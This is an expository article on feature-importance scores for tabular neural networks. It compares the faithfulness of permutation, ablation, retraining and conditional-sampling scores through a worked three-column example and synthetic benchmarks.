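# Feature-Importance Scores for Tabular Neural Networks and How Their Faithfulness Is Checked

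## What a feature-importance score claims about a tabular network

A feature-importance score is a number that expresses how much one column of a table, called a feature, matters to a model's predictions. A tabular neural network takes one row, such as a loan applicant or a patient, and predicts a value called the label. Borisov, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks and Tabular Data*, illustrate the format with rows from the Adult data set, a widely used extract from the United States census. One row describes a 39-year-old man with a bachelor's degree and a clerical job, and its label records that he earned no more than $50,000. A network trained on such rows combines the columns through thousands of learned weights, and no single weight corresponds to age or education. Researchers use importance scores to try to identify which columns the predictions depend on.

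People act on the resulting rankings. A regulator may use one to check whether a credit model uses a column it should not. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor with a panel of biomarkers, who may want to know which ones are associated with a disease and which tests the clinic could drop because the others supply the same information. Biologists rank genes by their importance to a model and study the top-ranked ones in the laboratory. If a ranking is wrong, a regulator can approve a biased credit model, or biologists can study the wrong gene.

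### From columns to inputs

A neural network accepts only numbers, so software has to convert each row first. Software usually standardises a numerical column by subtracting the column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts age in years and income in dollars on a comparable scale. The simplest way to convert a categorical column such as occupation is to give each category an integer code (clerical = 0, managerial = 1), but this imposes an order that the categories do not have. One-hot encoding avoids this by creating one input per category, with a 1 for the category observed and a 0 for the rest. An embedding gives each category a short list of numbers, which the network learns during training.

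One column can therefore become several inputs. For example, RealMLP, a plain network that Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024) presented in *Better by Default*, one-hot encodes columns with up to eight categories and embeds those with more. It centres each numerical column on its median, divides by the spread of the middle half of the values, and smoothly squeezes the result into the range from −3 to 3 to limit the effect of outliers. A separate small network for each numerical column then turns the scaled value into four inputs, namely the value itself and three learned mixtures of cosines of it. An occupation column with six categories therefore becomes six inputs, and an age column becomes four.

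A tabular network may receive one column as several inputs, such as six for occupation, one per category. A method that scores each input must therefore combine the scores within each column before it can rank columns. If a method works by changing inputs, it must change all of a column's inputs together, because changing only one of the occupation inputs would describe a person with two occupations or none.

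In some recent models, each input combines values from several columns. *Seldon TFM family* (Neuralk-AI Research Team, 2026) describes a model that embeds each cell together with the cells one and three places further along the same row. The vector at the position of "age" therefore also carries the values of two other columns, so a score read at that position is not a score for age alone. The model averages several passes with the columns in different orders, so the columns combined with age change from pass to pass.

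### The networks in use

Plain networks, or multilayer perceptrons, pass the inputs through a stack of layers. RealMLP, for example, has three hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Other designs add gates or masks that weight or select features. A gate is a learned number that multiplies a feature before the rest of the network uses it. A mask is a set of weights over the features, many of them zero, that selects what one step of the network receives. TabNet is the best-known network with masks. The two groups overlap, since RealMLP also multiplies each input by a separate learned factor, which Holzmüller and colleagues added to encourage a soft selection of features.

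Transformers represent parts of a table as separate vectors and combine them using attention weights, which determine how much information each position takes from the others. TabTransformer does this for categorical columns, and SAINT applies attention across both rows and columns. Tabular foundation models, most of which are also transformers, are pretrained on many tables, often synthetic ones. Given a new table, they use the labelled rows to predict the labels of the remaining rows without further training.

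In 2022 Borisov and colleagues found that ensembles of decision trees still outperformed neural networks on most tables, but that finding is now out of date. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets. Foundation models led on small tables and on tables whose test rows were a random sample. Trees and conventionally trained networks still led on large tables and where the test rows came from groups absent from training, such as a new hospital. According to the Neuralk-AI team, foundation models ranked above tuned tree ensembles on TabArena, a public leaderboard, by November 2026.

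Gates, masks and attention weights appeal to people who want to rank features because they look like importance scores and can be read from the network without extra computation. Plain networks contain no such numbers, apart from factors like RealMLP's, so people usually compute scores for them after training.

### Local and global scores

A local score is about one prediction, such as how much an applicant's income contributed to their refusal. A global score is about the model's behavior over a whole dataset. The two can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a network outputs 0 when a feature is negative and the feature's value otherwise. In a row where the feature is −2, small changes to it don't affect the output, so the local reliance is zero. Over a dataset that includes positive values, the output still depends on the feature.

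In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) set out the logic for scores of exactly zero. A function that does not depend on a feature anywhere also does not depend on it near any given row, and so its slope with respect to that feature is zero at that row. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, x² has slope zero at x = 0, although any step away from 0 changes its value. A zero in one local explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the feature.

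Global scores also differ in whether they use the labels. Some, such as permutation and ablation scores, measure how much worse the predictions become when a feature is disturbed or missing. Others, such as averages of local scores, measure only how the output changes. A column with little value as a predictor can score high on either kind if the model relies heavily on it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

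The standard vocabulary for judging explanations comes from research on language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". For an importance score, the relevant part of that process is reliance, which is how much the output of the fixed, trained network depends on the feature. A score is faithful to the degree that it reflects reliance, whether or not it looks sensible.

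If a credit model's scores rank income first and postcode last, loan officers will find the ranking reasonable. The ranking is plausible but unfaithful if the network in fact relies on postcode. A faithful ranking can also look absurd, for example when a hospital's network has learned a pattern in patient identification numbers, and the absurd result is then useful because it exposes that pattern. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

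Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone able to judge faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions with an explanation does not measure it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words of a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system, even though the highlights would reflect nothing in the model's reasoning. Yet Ewald and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners chose among explanation methods largely by superficial criteria, such as publication year or agreement with their own intuition.

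Building the score into the network does not guarantee that the score is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other, and *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) has since applied their phrase "plausible but not faithful" to learned gates.

Strict faithfulness is impossible because an explanation is an approximation. A list with one number per column cannot reproduce a function with thousands of weights, so the two will always disagree on some rows. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should stop collecting single counterexamples and ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of the inputs.

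### Three questions behind one ranking

Readers often treat one ranking as the answer to three different questions. Raskutti and colleagues formalize each question by defining when a feature is irrelevant.

A feature-importance score may be a claim about which features a trained network relies on. A feature is irrelevant in this sense if changing it alone never changes the output f(x). This depends only on the network, so a second network trained on the same table may rely on different features.

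**What information do the data hold about the label?** This question is about the data alone, not the network, and it has two versions: whether a feature carries information on its own, and whether it adds information once the other columns are known. Ewald and colleagues show with two small examples that neither implies the other. In the first, the label is 1 if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Each coin alone gives no information about the label, but the two together determine it. In the second, the label equals one column, and another column is a noisy copy of that one. The copy predicts the label well on its own but adds nothing once the original column is known.

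If a feature-importance score is meant to show what causes the label in the world, a feature is irrelevant when intervening to change its value would not change the label's distribution.

The first two answers can differ on real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used records of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then computed two versions of Shapley values, which average a feature's effect on the output over all orders in which features can be revealed. The version that breaks the correlations between columns gave body mass index a score of zero. The version that preserves them gave it a nonzero score, because body mass index correlates with columns the model does use. Both calculations were correct, but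 only the first describes what the model relies on.

A model can also depend on columns that have no connection with the label. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 rows in which two nearly identical columns were unrelated to the label, and fitted a linear model with interactions. The fitted model was very accurate and contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which cancels as long as the two columns move together, so it doesn't hurt the predictions. The function still depends on both columns, so a faithful score should give them some importance, and a scientist who read that score as evidence about the label would be misled.

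Which kind of Shapley value is more useful depends on the task. Chen and colleagues took a model of loan default and replaced each applicant's features with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from Shapley values that track the model. In a second experiment, they built an artificial drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, and Shapley values that follow the correlations in the data identified more of the 40. Neither experiment establishes that a high-scoring feature causes the real outcome. The loan experiment lowered the predicted risk of default without showing that anyone would become more likely to repay. In the gene experiment, the researchers chose the causal genes themselves. In real tissue, a gene that is only correlated with a cause could also receive a high score.

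An auditor of a credit model faces the same choice between kinds of irrelevance, which Raskutti and colleagues match to common definitions of fairness. In their reading, individual fairness requires that the prediction not respond to a protected attribute, such as sex, when all else is equal. Demographic parity requires that predictions be statistically independent of the attribute across the population. Counterfactual fairness requires that predictions not change if one intervenes on the attribute. A network that never receives the attribute automatically satisfies individual fairness, but it can fail the other two because the remaining columns may carry the same information.

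The most common mistake is to read a feature-importance score as a causal effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution (2026)* quotes published applied papers, including a claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. This is generally false even of the model, since such a score measures a contribution, not a slope. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects (2025)* uses scurvy to illustrate the mistake of reading a score as a cause in the real world. Vitamin C prevents scurvy, and boiling degrades the vitamin. A regression with no column for vitamin C can use only proxies for it, and a high score for a proxy identifies a predictor of scurvy, not the substance that prevents it.

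The answers agree under special conditions. Raskutti and colleagues prove that reliance and added information coincide when the model reproduces a noise-free label exactly and the other columns do not determine the feature. Their proof also requires some technical conditions on smoothness and the spread of the data. Association and causation coincide when the feature's values are assigned at random, as in a randomised trial. Ordinary tables of applicants or patients rarely meet either set of conditions.

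### A running example with three columns

A small artificial table makes the differences concrete. It has three features, X1, X2 and X3, which are jointly normal with mean 0 and variance 1. X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, and X3 is independent of both. The label is

Y = X1 + X3 + noise,

where the noise has mean 0 and is independent of all three columns. The network has learned

f = X1 + X3.

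The network does not use X2, and no function of the three columns predicts Y with a smaller expected squared error. Yet X2 alone predicts the label well. Its correlation with X1 + X3 is 0.9/√2, or about 0.64, compared with 0.71 for X1. Suppose also that the equation for Y describes the real process that generates the label.

| Question | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does f change when this column alone changes? | yes | no | yes |
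| Does the column alone carry information about Y? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does it add information once the other two are known? | yes | no | yes |
| Would changing it in the world change Y? | yes | depends on how X1 and X2 are linked | yes |

Two possible answers for the open X2 entry fit the same data. X1 might be a patient's temperature and X2 the reading of an imprecise thermometer, both on a standardised scale. Altering the reading then has no effect on Y. Or X2 might be the dose of a drug and X1 its level in the blood. Raising the dose by one unit then raises X1 by 0.9 on average, which also raises Y. The joint distribution of the columns and the label is the same in both cases, and so is the network, so no score computed from them can distinguish the two cases.

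A faithful score gives X2 zero. A faithful global score also gives X1 and X3 equal importance, because f adds them with equal weight and their values have the same spread. A method that gives X2 a nonzero score may reflect something true about the table, but it does not reflect what this network uses.

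## Permutation and ablation as measures of reliance

The most direct way to find out whether a trained network relies on a column is to corrupt that column and measure how much worse the predictions become. Researchers corrupt columns in several ways, which measure different things and can give different scores. In the three-column example, where the network has learned f = X1 + X3, the score of X1 is 2 under one procedure and 0.19 under another, and both are correct.

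### Shuffling a column

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. The procedure works with any trained model:

1. Run the model on a set of labelled rows and compute its average error.
2. Shuffle the values of column j among the rows, leaving the other columns and the labels in place.
3. Run the same model on the shuffled rows and compute the average error again.
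4. Subtract the original error from the new one.

In symbols,

PI(j) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f(x̃ᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ],

where n is the number of rows, L is a measure of error such as the squared difference, xᵢ is row i, and x̃ᵢ is the same row with its value in column j taken from a random row. Shuffling keeps the column's own distribution but destroys its connection to the label and to the other columns.

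In the example, let σ² be the variance of the noise. On the original rows the network misses only the noise, so its mean squared error is σ². After a shuffle of X1, each row holds a value X1′ from some other row, and the label minus the output is

(X1 + X3 + noise) − (X1′ + X3) = X1 − X1′ + noise.

X1 and X1′ are independent and each has variance 1, so the error is 2 + σ² and the rise is 2. The same calculation gives 2 for X3. The output does not contain X2, so shuffling it changes nothing and its score is 0, giving the pattern a faithful score should show.

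Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call this quantity model reliance and define it as a ratio of the two errors, so 1 means no reliance and 2 means the error doubles. The ratio depends on how noisy the labels are. For the same network, the ratio for X1 is 3 if σ² is 1 and 21 if σ² is 0.1, but the ranking of the columns does not change.

A score based on error can miss reliance altogether. Suppose a trained network computes X1 + X3 + 0.5N, where N is a fourth column of pure noise. On new rows, the N term adds 0.25 to the squared error both before and after the shuffle. The permutation importance of N is therefore 0, even though every prediction depends on N. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a column at all should compare outputs instead of errors. Here, shuffling N changes the output by 0.5 in mean square, which reveals the dependence.

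The choice of rows matters for the same reason. N would probably get a positive score on the training rows, since the network learned the term by fitting chance patterns in them. Breiman scored each tree on rows not used to train it. Fisher and colleagues prove that training rows can also give accurate estimates if there are enough of them and the class of models is not too complex.

### Replacing a column with a constant

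Fixed-model ablation also leaves the network alone, but it overwrites the whole column with one neutral value c, usually the mean of a numerical column or the most frequent category of a categorical one:

ABL(j) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with column j set to c)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ].

In the example, the mean of X1 is 0, so the label minus the output becomes X1 + noise. The error rises by 1 to 1 + σ². X3 also scores 1, and X2 scores 0. These values are half those from shuffling because a constant only removes the column's contribution, while shuffling also adds the contribution of an unrelated row.

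The ratio of one half holds for linear networks but not in general. If a patient's risk is lowest at average blood pressure and rises towards both extremes, setting everyone's blood pressure to the average gives everyone the lowest risk, not the average risk. If the network computes B² for a standardised column B and the label is B² plus noise, ablation raises the error by 3 and shuffling raises it by 4. Ablation distorts the scores of categorical features differently, because the score partly reflects how common the replacement category is. If 70% of applicants have clerical jobs, writing "clerical" into every row leaves 70% of the rows unchanged.

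Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, use a version without labels, the average absolute change in the output. In the example, this version gives about 0.80, 0 and 0.80. They applied it to networks that predict from several linked tables, on four databases with one regression and one classification task each. The resulting rankings mostly agreed with estimates of Shapley values in regression, but less so in classification. Ablation ran a median of 9.3 times faster than Kernel SHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values. The agreement is weak evidence that either method is faithful, because both used the same replacement values and would share any error those values cause.

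### Training again without the column

Retraining ablation, which statisticians call leave-one-covariate-out, compares two networks:

1. Train a network on all the columns and compute its error on test rows.
2. Delete column j and train a new network, f₋ⱼ, in the same way.
3. Compute the new network's error on the same test rows and subtract the first error.

LOCO(j) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f₋ⱼ(xᵢ without column j)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ].

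A new network trained without X1 can still estimate it from X2. The correlation is 0.9 and both columns have variance 1, so the best estimate is 0.9·X2 and the new network learns 0.9·X2 + X3. Its remaining error is X1 − 0.9·X2 plus the noise. The variance of X1 − 0.9·X2 is 1 − 2(0.9)(0.9) + 0.81 = 0.19, so the error rises by 0.19. X3 can't be estimated from the other columns, so deleting it raises the error by its full variance of 1. Deleting X2 doesn't raise the error.

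Retraining thus gives X1 less than a fifth of the score of X3, although the original network weights them equally. The retraining score measures what the other columns cannot replace. If X1 and X2 have correlation r, the score for X1 is 1 − r², which is about 0.02 at r = 0.99 and 0 if X2 is an exact copy. The original network relies on X1 just as much in all these cases, and the permutation score stays at 2. An auditor who used retraining could therefore clear a column that the deployed network fully relies on.

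Fisher and colleagues call the result algorithm reliance because it compares two models and does not measure how much either one relies on the column. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) takes the opposite view of redundancy and criticizes permutation importance because a column's score need not shrink as its correlation with another column approaches 1. That criticism is fair if the purpose is to find columns worth collecting, but this behavior is desirable when auditing a fixed network.

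### Drawing values that fit the rest of the row

Conditional permutation keeps the network fixed and replaces each value in a column with one that is plausible given the row's other columns. For example, an applicant's new age would come from people with similar education, work and income. The formula is the same as for permutation importance, except that the new value is drawn from the conditional distribution P(xⱼ | the other columns). In 2008, Carolin Strobl and colleagues proposed a version for random forests that shuffles a column only within groups of rows whose other columns are similar.

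In the example, X1 has mean 0.9·X2 and variance 0.19 given X2. The original value and the new draw are independent given X2, so their difference has variance 0.38, which is the score of X1. X3 is independent of the other columns, so a conditional draw is the same as a shuffle and its score is 2.

| Procedure | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the column | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Replace it with its mean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
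| Draw it conditionally on the other columns | 0.38 | 0 | 2 |
| Delete it and retrain | 0.19 | 0 | 1 |

X1's score is 19% of X3's under both conditional draws and retraining. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* notes that the two procedures estimate the same target. Their scores still differ by a factor of two, the same factor as between shuffling a feature and replacing it with a constant.

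### Rows unlike any in training

Shuffling gives the right ranking here because the network computes X1 + X3 even for combinations of X1 and X2 that never occur in the table. We can't assume a real network will do this. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a table that records sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

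The same thing happens in the example, though it is harder to see. In the original rows, X1 has a standard deviation of 0.44 around 0.9·X2, and only about 3 rows in 1,000 lie more than three standard deviations from that value. After a shuffle, a third of the rows lie that far away, and training constrains the network's output for such rows almost not at all.

Suppose the network computes X1 + X3 and adds 3 whenever X1 and X2 differ by 2 or more. The gap exceeds 2 in fewer than one in 100,000 real rows, so an ordinary test set would not reveal the jump. Shuffling X2 pushes the gap above 2 in 16% of the rows, and each of them adds 3² = 9 to the squared error, which gives X2 a score of 1.42. Shuffling X1 gives 3.42, and X3 stays at 2. A reader of these scores would conclude that X1 matters far more than X3 and that X2 matters too. The scores are faithful to the function, which does depend on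 X2 in that region, but they reflect behavior that the network almost never shows on real rows. Replacing X2 with its mean has the same problem, because a row with X1 above 2 and X2 at 0 is just as unrealistic, and it gives X2 a score of 0.41.

Hooker and colleagues looked for this effect in simulations where they set each column's true importance. They generated labels as a weighted sum of ten columns plus a little noise. Five columns had a weight of 1, one had a weight of 0, and the other weights ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. Two of the columns with weight 1 had a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9, and the rest were independent. On each of 50 tables with 2,000 rows, they trained a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, then ranked the columns by permutation importance. With independent columns, all three models gave the true order. With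 the parameter at 0.9, the forest and the network ranked the correlated pair above the three other columns with the same weight, and often above the column with a weight of 1.2. The linear model kept the true order because its fitted slopes stay the same outside the data.

Hooker and colleagues ran a smaller simulation that helps to explain the result for networks. The label depended on only one column, and a second, irrelevant column was strongly correlated with the first, much like X2 in the example. The 100 networks they trained on such data disagreed sharply with one another on rows unlike the training rows. A network's prediction for an unrealistic row therefore depends largely on chance in training, and this random variation adds to the error after a shuffle. Forests had a more systematic problem, since their predictions began to follow the irrelevant column far from the training data.

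Correlated columns do not always get inflated permutation scores. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-column simulation with different software. Their networks explained about 99% of the variance in new rows, and the correlated pair's permutation scores stayed close to the values for independent columns. Only the forest gave the pair inflated scores. Both groups used small networks and a linear label, so neither result shows how large the inflation is in a modern tabular network with dozens of correlated columns.

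### Remedies and their costs

Every remedy that Hooker and colleagues recommend requires at least one more model, to predict either the label or the column in question. Retraining requires a new network for each column, so a table with 100 columns needs 100 extra training runs, but the original and retrained networks make predictions only for realistic rows. Pretrained tabular models need no training on a new table, so they have different computing requirements.

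Conditional sampling avoids retraining but needs a model of how each column depends on the others. If the other columns are few and discrete, Fisher and colleagues suggest swapping values only between rows that match on all of them. Exact matches are rare in wider tables, so for those they suggest predicting the column from the others and shuffling only the residuals, the parts that the prediction misses. This assumes that the residuals have the same distribution in every row. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for importance scores, compares several samplers. Conditional inference trees and adversarial random forests can both handle a mixture of numerical and categorical columns, but the forests are more flexible and take more computation. A poor sampler brings back the unrealistic rows that conditional sampling is meant to avoid. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated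 Local Effects* points out that this also happens when there are many columns, because the groups of "similar" rows within which values are shuffled have to be wide.

Knockoffs are synthetic columns that imitate the correlations among the real ones but carry no extra information about the label. An experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows why preserving these correlations matters even when the model is retrained. They added noise columns, each with a correlation of 0.7 with a real column, and tested whether tree ensembles needed them. A valid test at the 5% level should give false positives about 5% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the noise columns and retrained, the false-positive rate was well above 5% in many settings. With knockoffs or true conditional draws, it was close to 5%. They therefore consider conditional sampling combined with retraining essentially the gold standard,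 although it also requires the most computation.

Borgonovo and colleagues designed a cheaper restricted permutation for a fixed model:

1. Convert every column to normal scores, by replacing each value with the value at the same quantile of a standard normal distribution.
2. Predict the scores of column j from those of the other columns with a flexible regression.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the rows.
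4. Add each shuffled residual to the row's prediction.
5. Convert the results back to the column's original scale.

The middle steps come from Fisher and colleagues. The conversion to quantiles is new, and it keeps every value within the column's observed range. In an illustration with two uniform columns correlated at 0.95, shuffling plain residuals put some points outside the range of the data, and the new procedure did not. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the old ones if the columns have a Gaussian copula, meaning they would be jointly normal after the conversion in the first step. Unordered categories such as occupation have no natural quantiles, so the guarantee does not easily extend to them. A second version of the method replaces the residual steps with knockoffs.

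They tested both versions on the Boston Housing data, which has 506 rows, 13 columns and house values as the label. For a linear regression with interaction terms, ordinary shuffling gave the column for large-lot zoning a score of about 220. The variance of the label is only 84, so the shuffled predictions were far worse than guessing the average value for every house. The restricted permutation reduced the score to 0.72, while the knockoff version left it at 54. The score for the crime rate fell from about 95 to 0.65. Extrapolation was clearly responsible for the high scores, because the predictions after an ordinary shuffle had a long tail of extreme values that disappeared under the restricted permutation. Comparing the distribution of predictions before and after a shuffle is an easy way to check for this problem.

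Results on the same data were better for a neural network with two layers of seven neurons, where all three procedures ranked highway access and property tax as the top two features. However, the ordinary score for highway access was still about four times the restricted one.

### Reliance or unique information

A gap as large as that factor of four can arise without any extrapolation error. In the example, the score of X1 falls from 2 to 0.38, a factor of more than five, even though the network is exactly linear and makes no extrapolation error. The score falls because conditional draws preserve the information X2 carries about X1. Highway access and property tax are strongly correlated in the Boston data, so at least part of the gap there probably has the same cause.

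The ten-column simulation has the same ambiguity. Borgonovo and colleagues judged each procedure against a reference score computed from the true function with conditional draws. This reference is 0.033 for each column of the correlated pair, and their restricted scores for the network came close to it. The ordinary permutation scores stayed near 0.167, which they count as an error. But 0.167 is the right measure of reliance for a model with a weight of 1 on a column distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, because shuffling should give a score of twice the column's variance, which is 1/12.

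Suppose instead that training on the example table had produced 0.9·X2 + X3, which relies on X2 and ignores X1. Its error is only 0.19 higher than that of the original network. Ordinary shuffling gives X1, X2 and X3 scores of 0, 1.62 and 2. Conditional permutation gives them 0, 0 and 2, so X2 gets no importance even though the network relies on it. Once X1 and X3 are known, X2 holds no further information about the label. Swapping X2 for a conditional draw therefore leaves the joint distribution of columns and label unchanged, and so doesn't change the expected error of any network.

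| What the network computes | Ordinary shuffle (X1, X2, X3) | Conditional draws (X1, X2, X3) |
|---|---|---|
| X1 + X3 | 2, 0, 2 | 0.38, 0, 2 |
| X1 + X3, plus 3 where X1 and X2 differ by more than 2 | 3.42, 1.42, 2 | 0.38, 0, 2 |
| 0.9·X2 + X3 | 0, 1.62, 2 | 0, 0, 2 |

Restricted permutation therefore no longer measures reliance, because its score is positive only if the network uses a column and that column has information about the label that the others lack. Borgonovo and colleagues accordingly describe their scores as measuring a feature's unique contribution. Fisher and colleagues give an example where this is the useful quantity. Age and accumulated wealth may both predict promotion, and an analyst may want to know how much a model gains from wealth beyond what age already supplies. Hooker and colleagues also state that their purpose is to learn about the process behind the data, not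 to audit a fixed model.

Small changes near real rows may be a way to measure reliance without extrapolating. Borgonovo and colleagues also tried an index that divides a column's range into narrow intervals, moves rows from one end of an interval to the other, and averages the squared slope of the output. In their simulation, it gave the correlated pair the same importance as the three other columns with a weight of 1, as a measure of reliance should. They warn that their interval-based indices are sensitive to the choice of grid.

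### Interactions and groups of columns

Disturbing one column at a time can count an interaction twice. Suppose a network computes A × B from two independent standardised columns, and the label is that product plus noise. Shuffling either column alone raises the mean squared error by 2, and so does shuffling both. The separate scores therefore add up to twice the joint effect.

Redundant columns can score zero even when the network relies on them. Suppose two columns record the same diagnosis and the network predicts high risk if either contains "yes". Ablation replaces one column with its most common value, "no". The other column still contains "yes" for every patient with the disease, so no prediction changes. Each column therefore scores zero, although overwriting both would change the prediction for every patient with the disease. Shapley values detect this reliance because they also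 measure each column's effect while the other is hidden, but they require much more computation. To test a ranking, researchers remove columns cumulatively in order of their scores, which produces a deletion curve.

Treating correlated columns as a block solves several of these problems. Shuffling X1 and X2 as a block means moving each pair of values together to another row. The block's score is 2, and every new row is realistic because X3 is independent of both columns. The network with the hidden jump also gets 2. Deleting the block and retraining gives a score of 1, the same as deleting X3, whereas the separate scores of 0.19 and 0 make the pair look almost irrelevant. Hooker and colleagues call the joint removal of pairs, followed by retraining, the most reliable check they know for this kind of masking. However, a block's score does not show which of its columns the network uses, and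 in a table where most columns correlate, the block may include nearly all of them.

The simplest way to keep a categorical column's one-hot inputs together is to shuffle the column before encoding it. Ablation raises a further problem, because replacing the one-hot inputs with their means describes a person who is, say, 20% clerical and 5% managerial. Inserting the most frequent category, as Levi-Yosefi and colleagues do, avoids this.

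### Repeated shuffles and different seeds

Shuffling is random, so the score varies from shuffle to shuffle. In the example, ignoring the noise in the label, the standard deviation of X1's score is about 2/√n, which is 0.2 for 100 test rows and 0.06 for 1,000. Averaging ten shuffles of the 100 rows also reduces it to about 0.06. Fisher and colleagues remove this randomness entirely by averaging over every possible pairing of one row's value with another row, but this takes n(n − 1) predictions, or 999,000 for 1,000 rows. Their alternative needs fewer predictions. It splits the rows into two halves and swaps the column between them.

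Repeating the shuffle does not account for differences between networks. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce networks with similar accuracy but different reliance on a column, as X1 + X3 and 0.9·X2 + X3 illustrate. Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a column among all models in a class that have error close to a reference model's. They show how to compute this range for linear and kernel models but leave neural networks as an open problem. In practice, people train several networks and look at the spread, but these networks may not include the ones with the lowest and highest reliance.

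*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) recommends combining models before scoring them instead of averaging the scores of separate models. Its analysis shows that when a permutation score is used to estimate the ideal predictor's score, the error grows in proportion to the difference between the fitted model and the ideal predictor, so a better model gives a more accurate score. This holds only if shuffled rows stay within the range of the data. The advice suits someone studying the data, but a bank that has deployed a particular network needs that network's own scores, even if they are unusual.

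Retraining scores also vary with the random seed, because the two networks being compared differ by chance as well as by the missing column. In the example, X2 has a true score of 0, but a single pair of training runs could easily give it a small positive or negative score. With five seeds per column, a table of 100 columns needs 500 extra training runs.

### Matching the baseline to the question

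To find out whether a credit model responds to an applicant's sex, an auditor should shuffle that column without retraining the model and measure how much the output changes. If shuffling produces extreme predictions like those in the housing data, the score is unreliable, and smaller changes that keep the rows close to real ones are a better guide.

A hospital may instead want to know how much accuracy its network will lose when a laboratory result is missing. If the hospital's software fills the gap with the mean, ablation with that same mean measures the expected loss, because the mean is the value the network will receive.

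A clinic deciding whether to stop paying for a blood test should retrain the model without that test, since it would do the same if it dropped the test. Before dropping more than one test, it should also retrain without groups of similar tests. A scientist who wants to know whether a biomarker adds information beyond the others should replace its values with draws conditioned on the others, preferably with retraining.

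To find out whether a biomarker is associated with the disease on its own, which none of these procedures can show, one trains a model on that column alone and compares it with a model that has no columns. In the example, the reduction in squared error is 1 for X1, 0.81 for X2 and 1 for X3, so X2 comes close to X1 and X3 even though the original network uses only those two.

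## How a score is tested for faithfulness

Permutation and ablation measure a network's reliance on its inputs directly, by changing the inputs and recording the effect. Gradients, gates and attention weights do not, so researchers have to test whether these scores reflect what the network uses. They can check whether a score ranks highly the informative columns planted in artificial data, delete columns in ranked order and measure the effect, compare the score with another score, or alter the network and check whether the score changes. An unfaithful score can pass any of these tests, and some of them can also reject a faithful score.

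### Recovering planted columns

To run a recovery test, a researcher invents a rule that turns a few columns into a label, adds columns of noise, trains a network on this data and checks whether the score ranks the columns in the rule above the noise. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) used four such rules to test L2X, which trains a second network, the selector, to choose a fixed number of columns for each row. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) proposed a selector that can choose a different number of columns for each row. Six data sets, Syn1 to Syn6, have since become the usual benchmark for such methods. Each row has eleven values drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + g). The rules for g, as given in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), are as follows.

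| Data set | g | Columns in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | exp(x₁x₂) | 1, 2 |
| Syn2 | exp(x₃² + x₄² + x₅² + x₆² − 4) | 3 to 6 |
| Syn3 | exp(−10 sin(0.2x₇) + abs(x₈) + x₉ + exp(−x₁₀) − 2.4) | 7 to 10 |
| Syn4 | as Syn1 if x₁₁ < 0, otherwise as Syn2 | 11, with 1 and 2 or 3 to 6 |
| Syn5 | as Syn1 if x₁₁ < 0, otherwise as Syn3 | 11, with 1 and 2 or 7 to 10 |
| Syn6 | as Syn2 if x₁₁ < 0, otherwise as Syn3 | 11, with 3 to 6 or 7 to 10 |

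In Syn1, neither of the two relevant columns alone gives any information about the label. In Syn4 to Syn6, column 11 determines which other columns affect the label, so the relevant columns differ from row to row and only a local score can identify them correctly for every row.

The result is usually a true positive rate, the share of relevant columns that the method selects, and a false discovery rate, the share of its selections that are irrelevant. A method that selects all eleven columns in Syn1 has a perfect true positive rate but a false discovery rate of 9/11, or 82%, so neither rate is very informative without the other. Chen, Song and colleagues instead reported the median rank of the relevant columns, which is at best 1.5 with two relevant columns and 2.5 with four.

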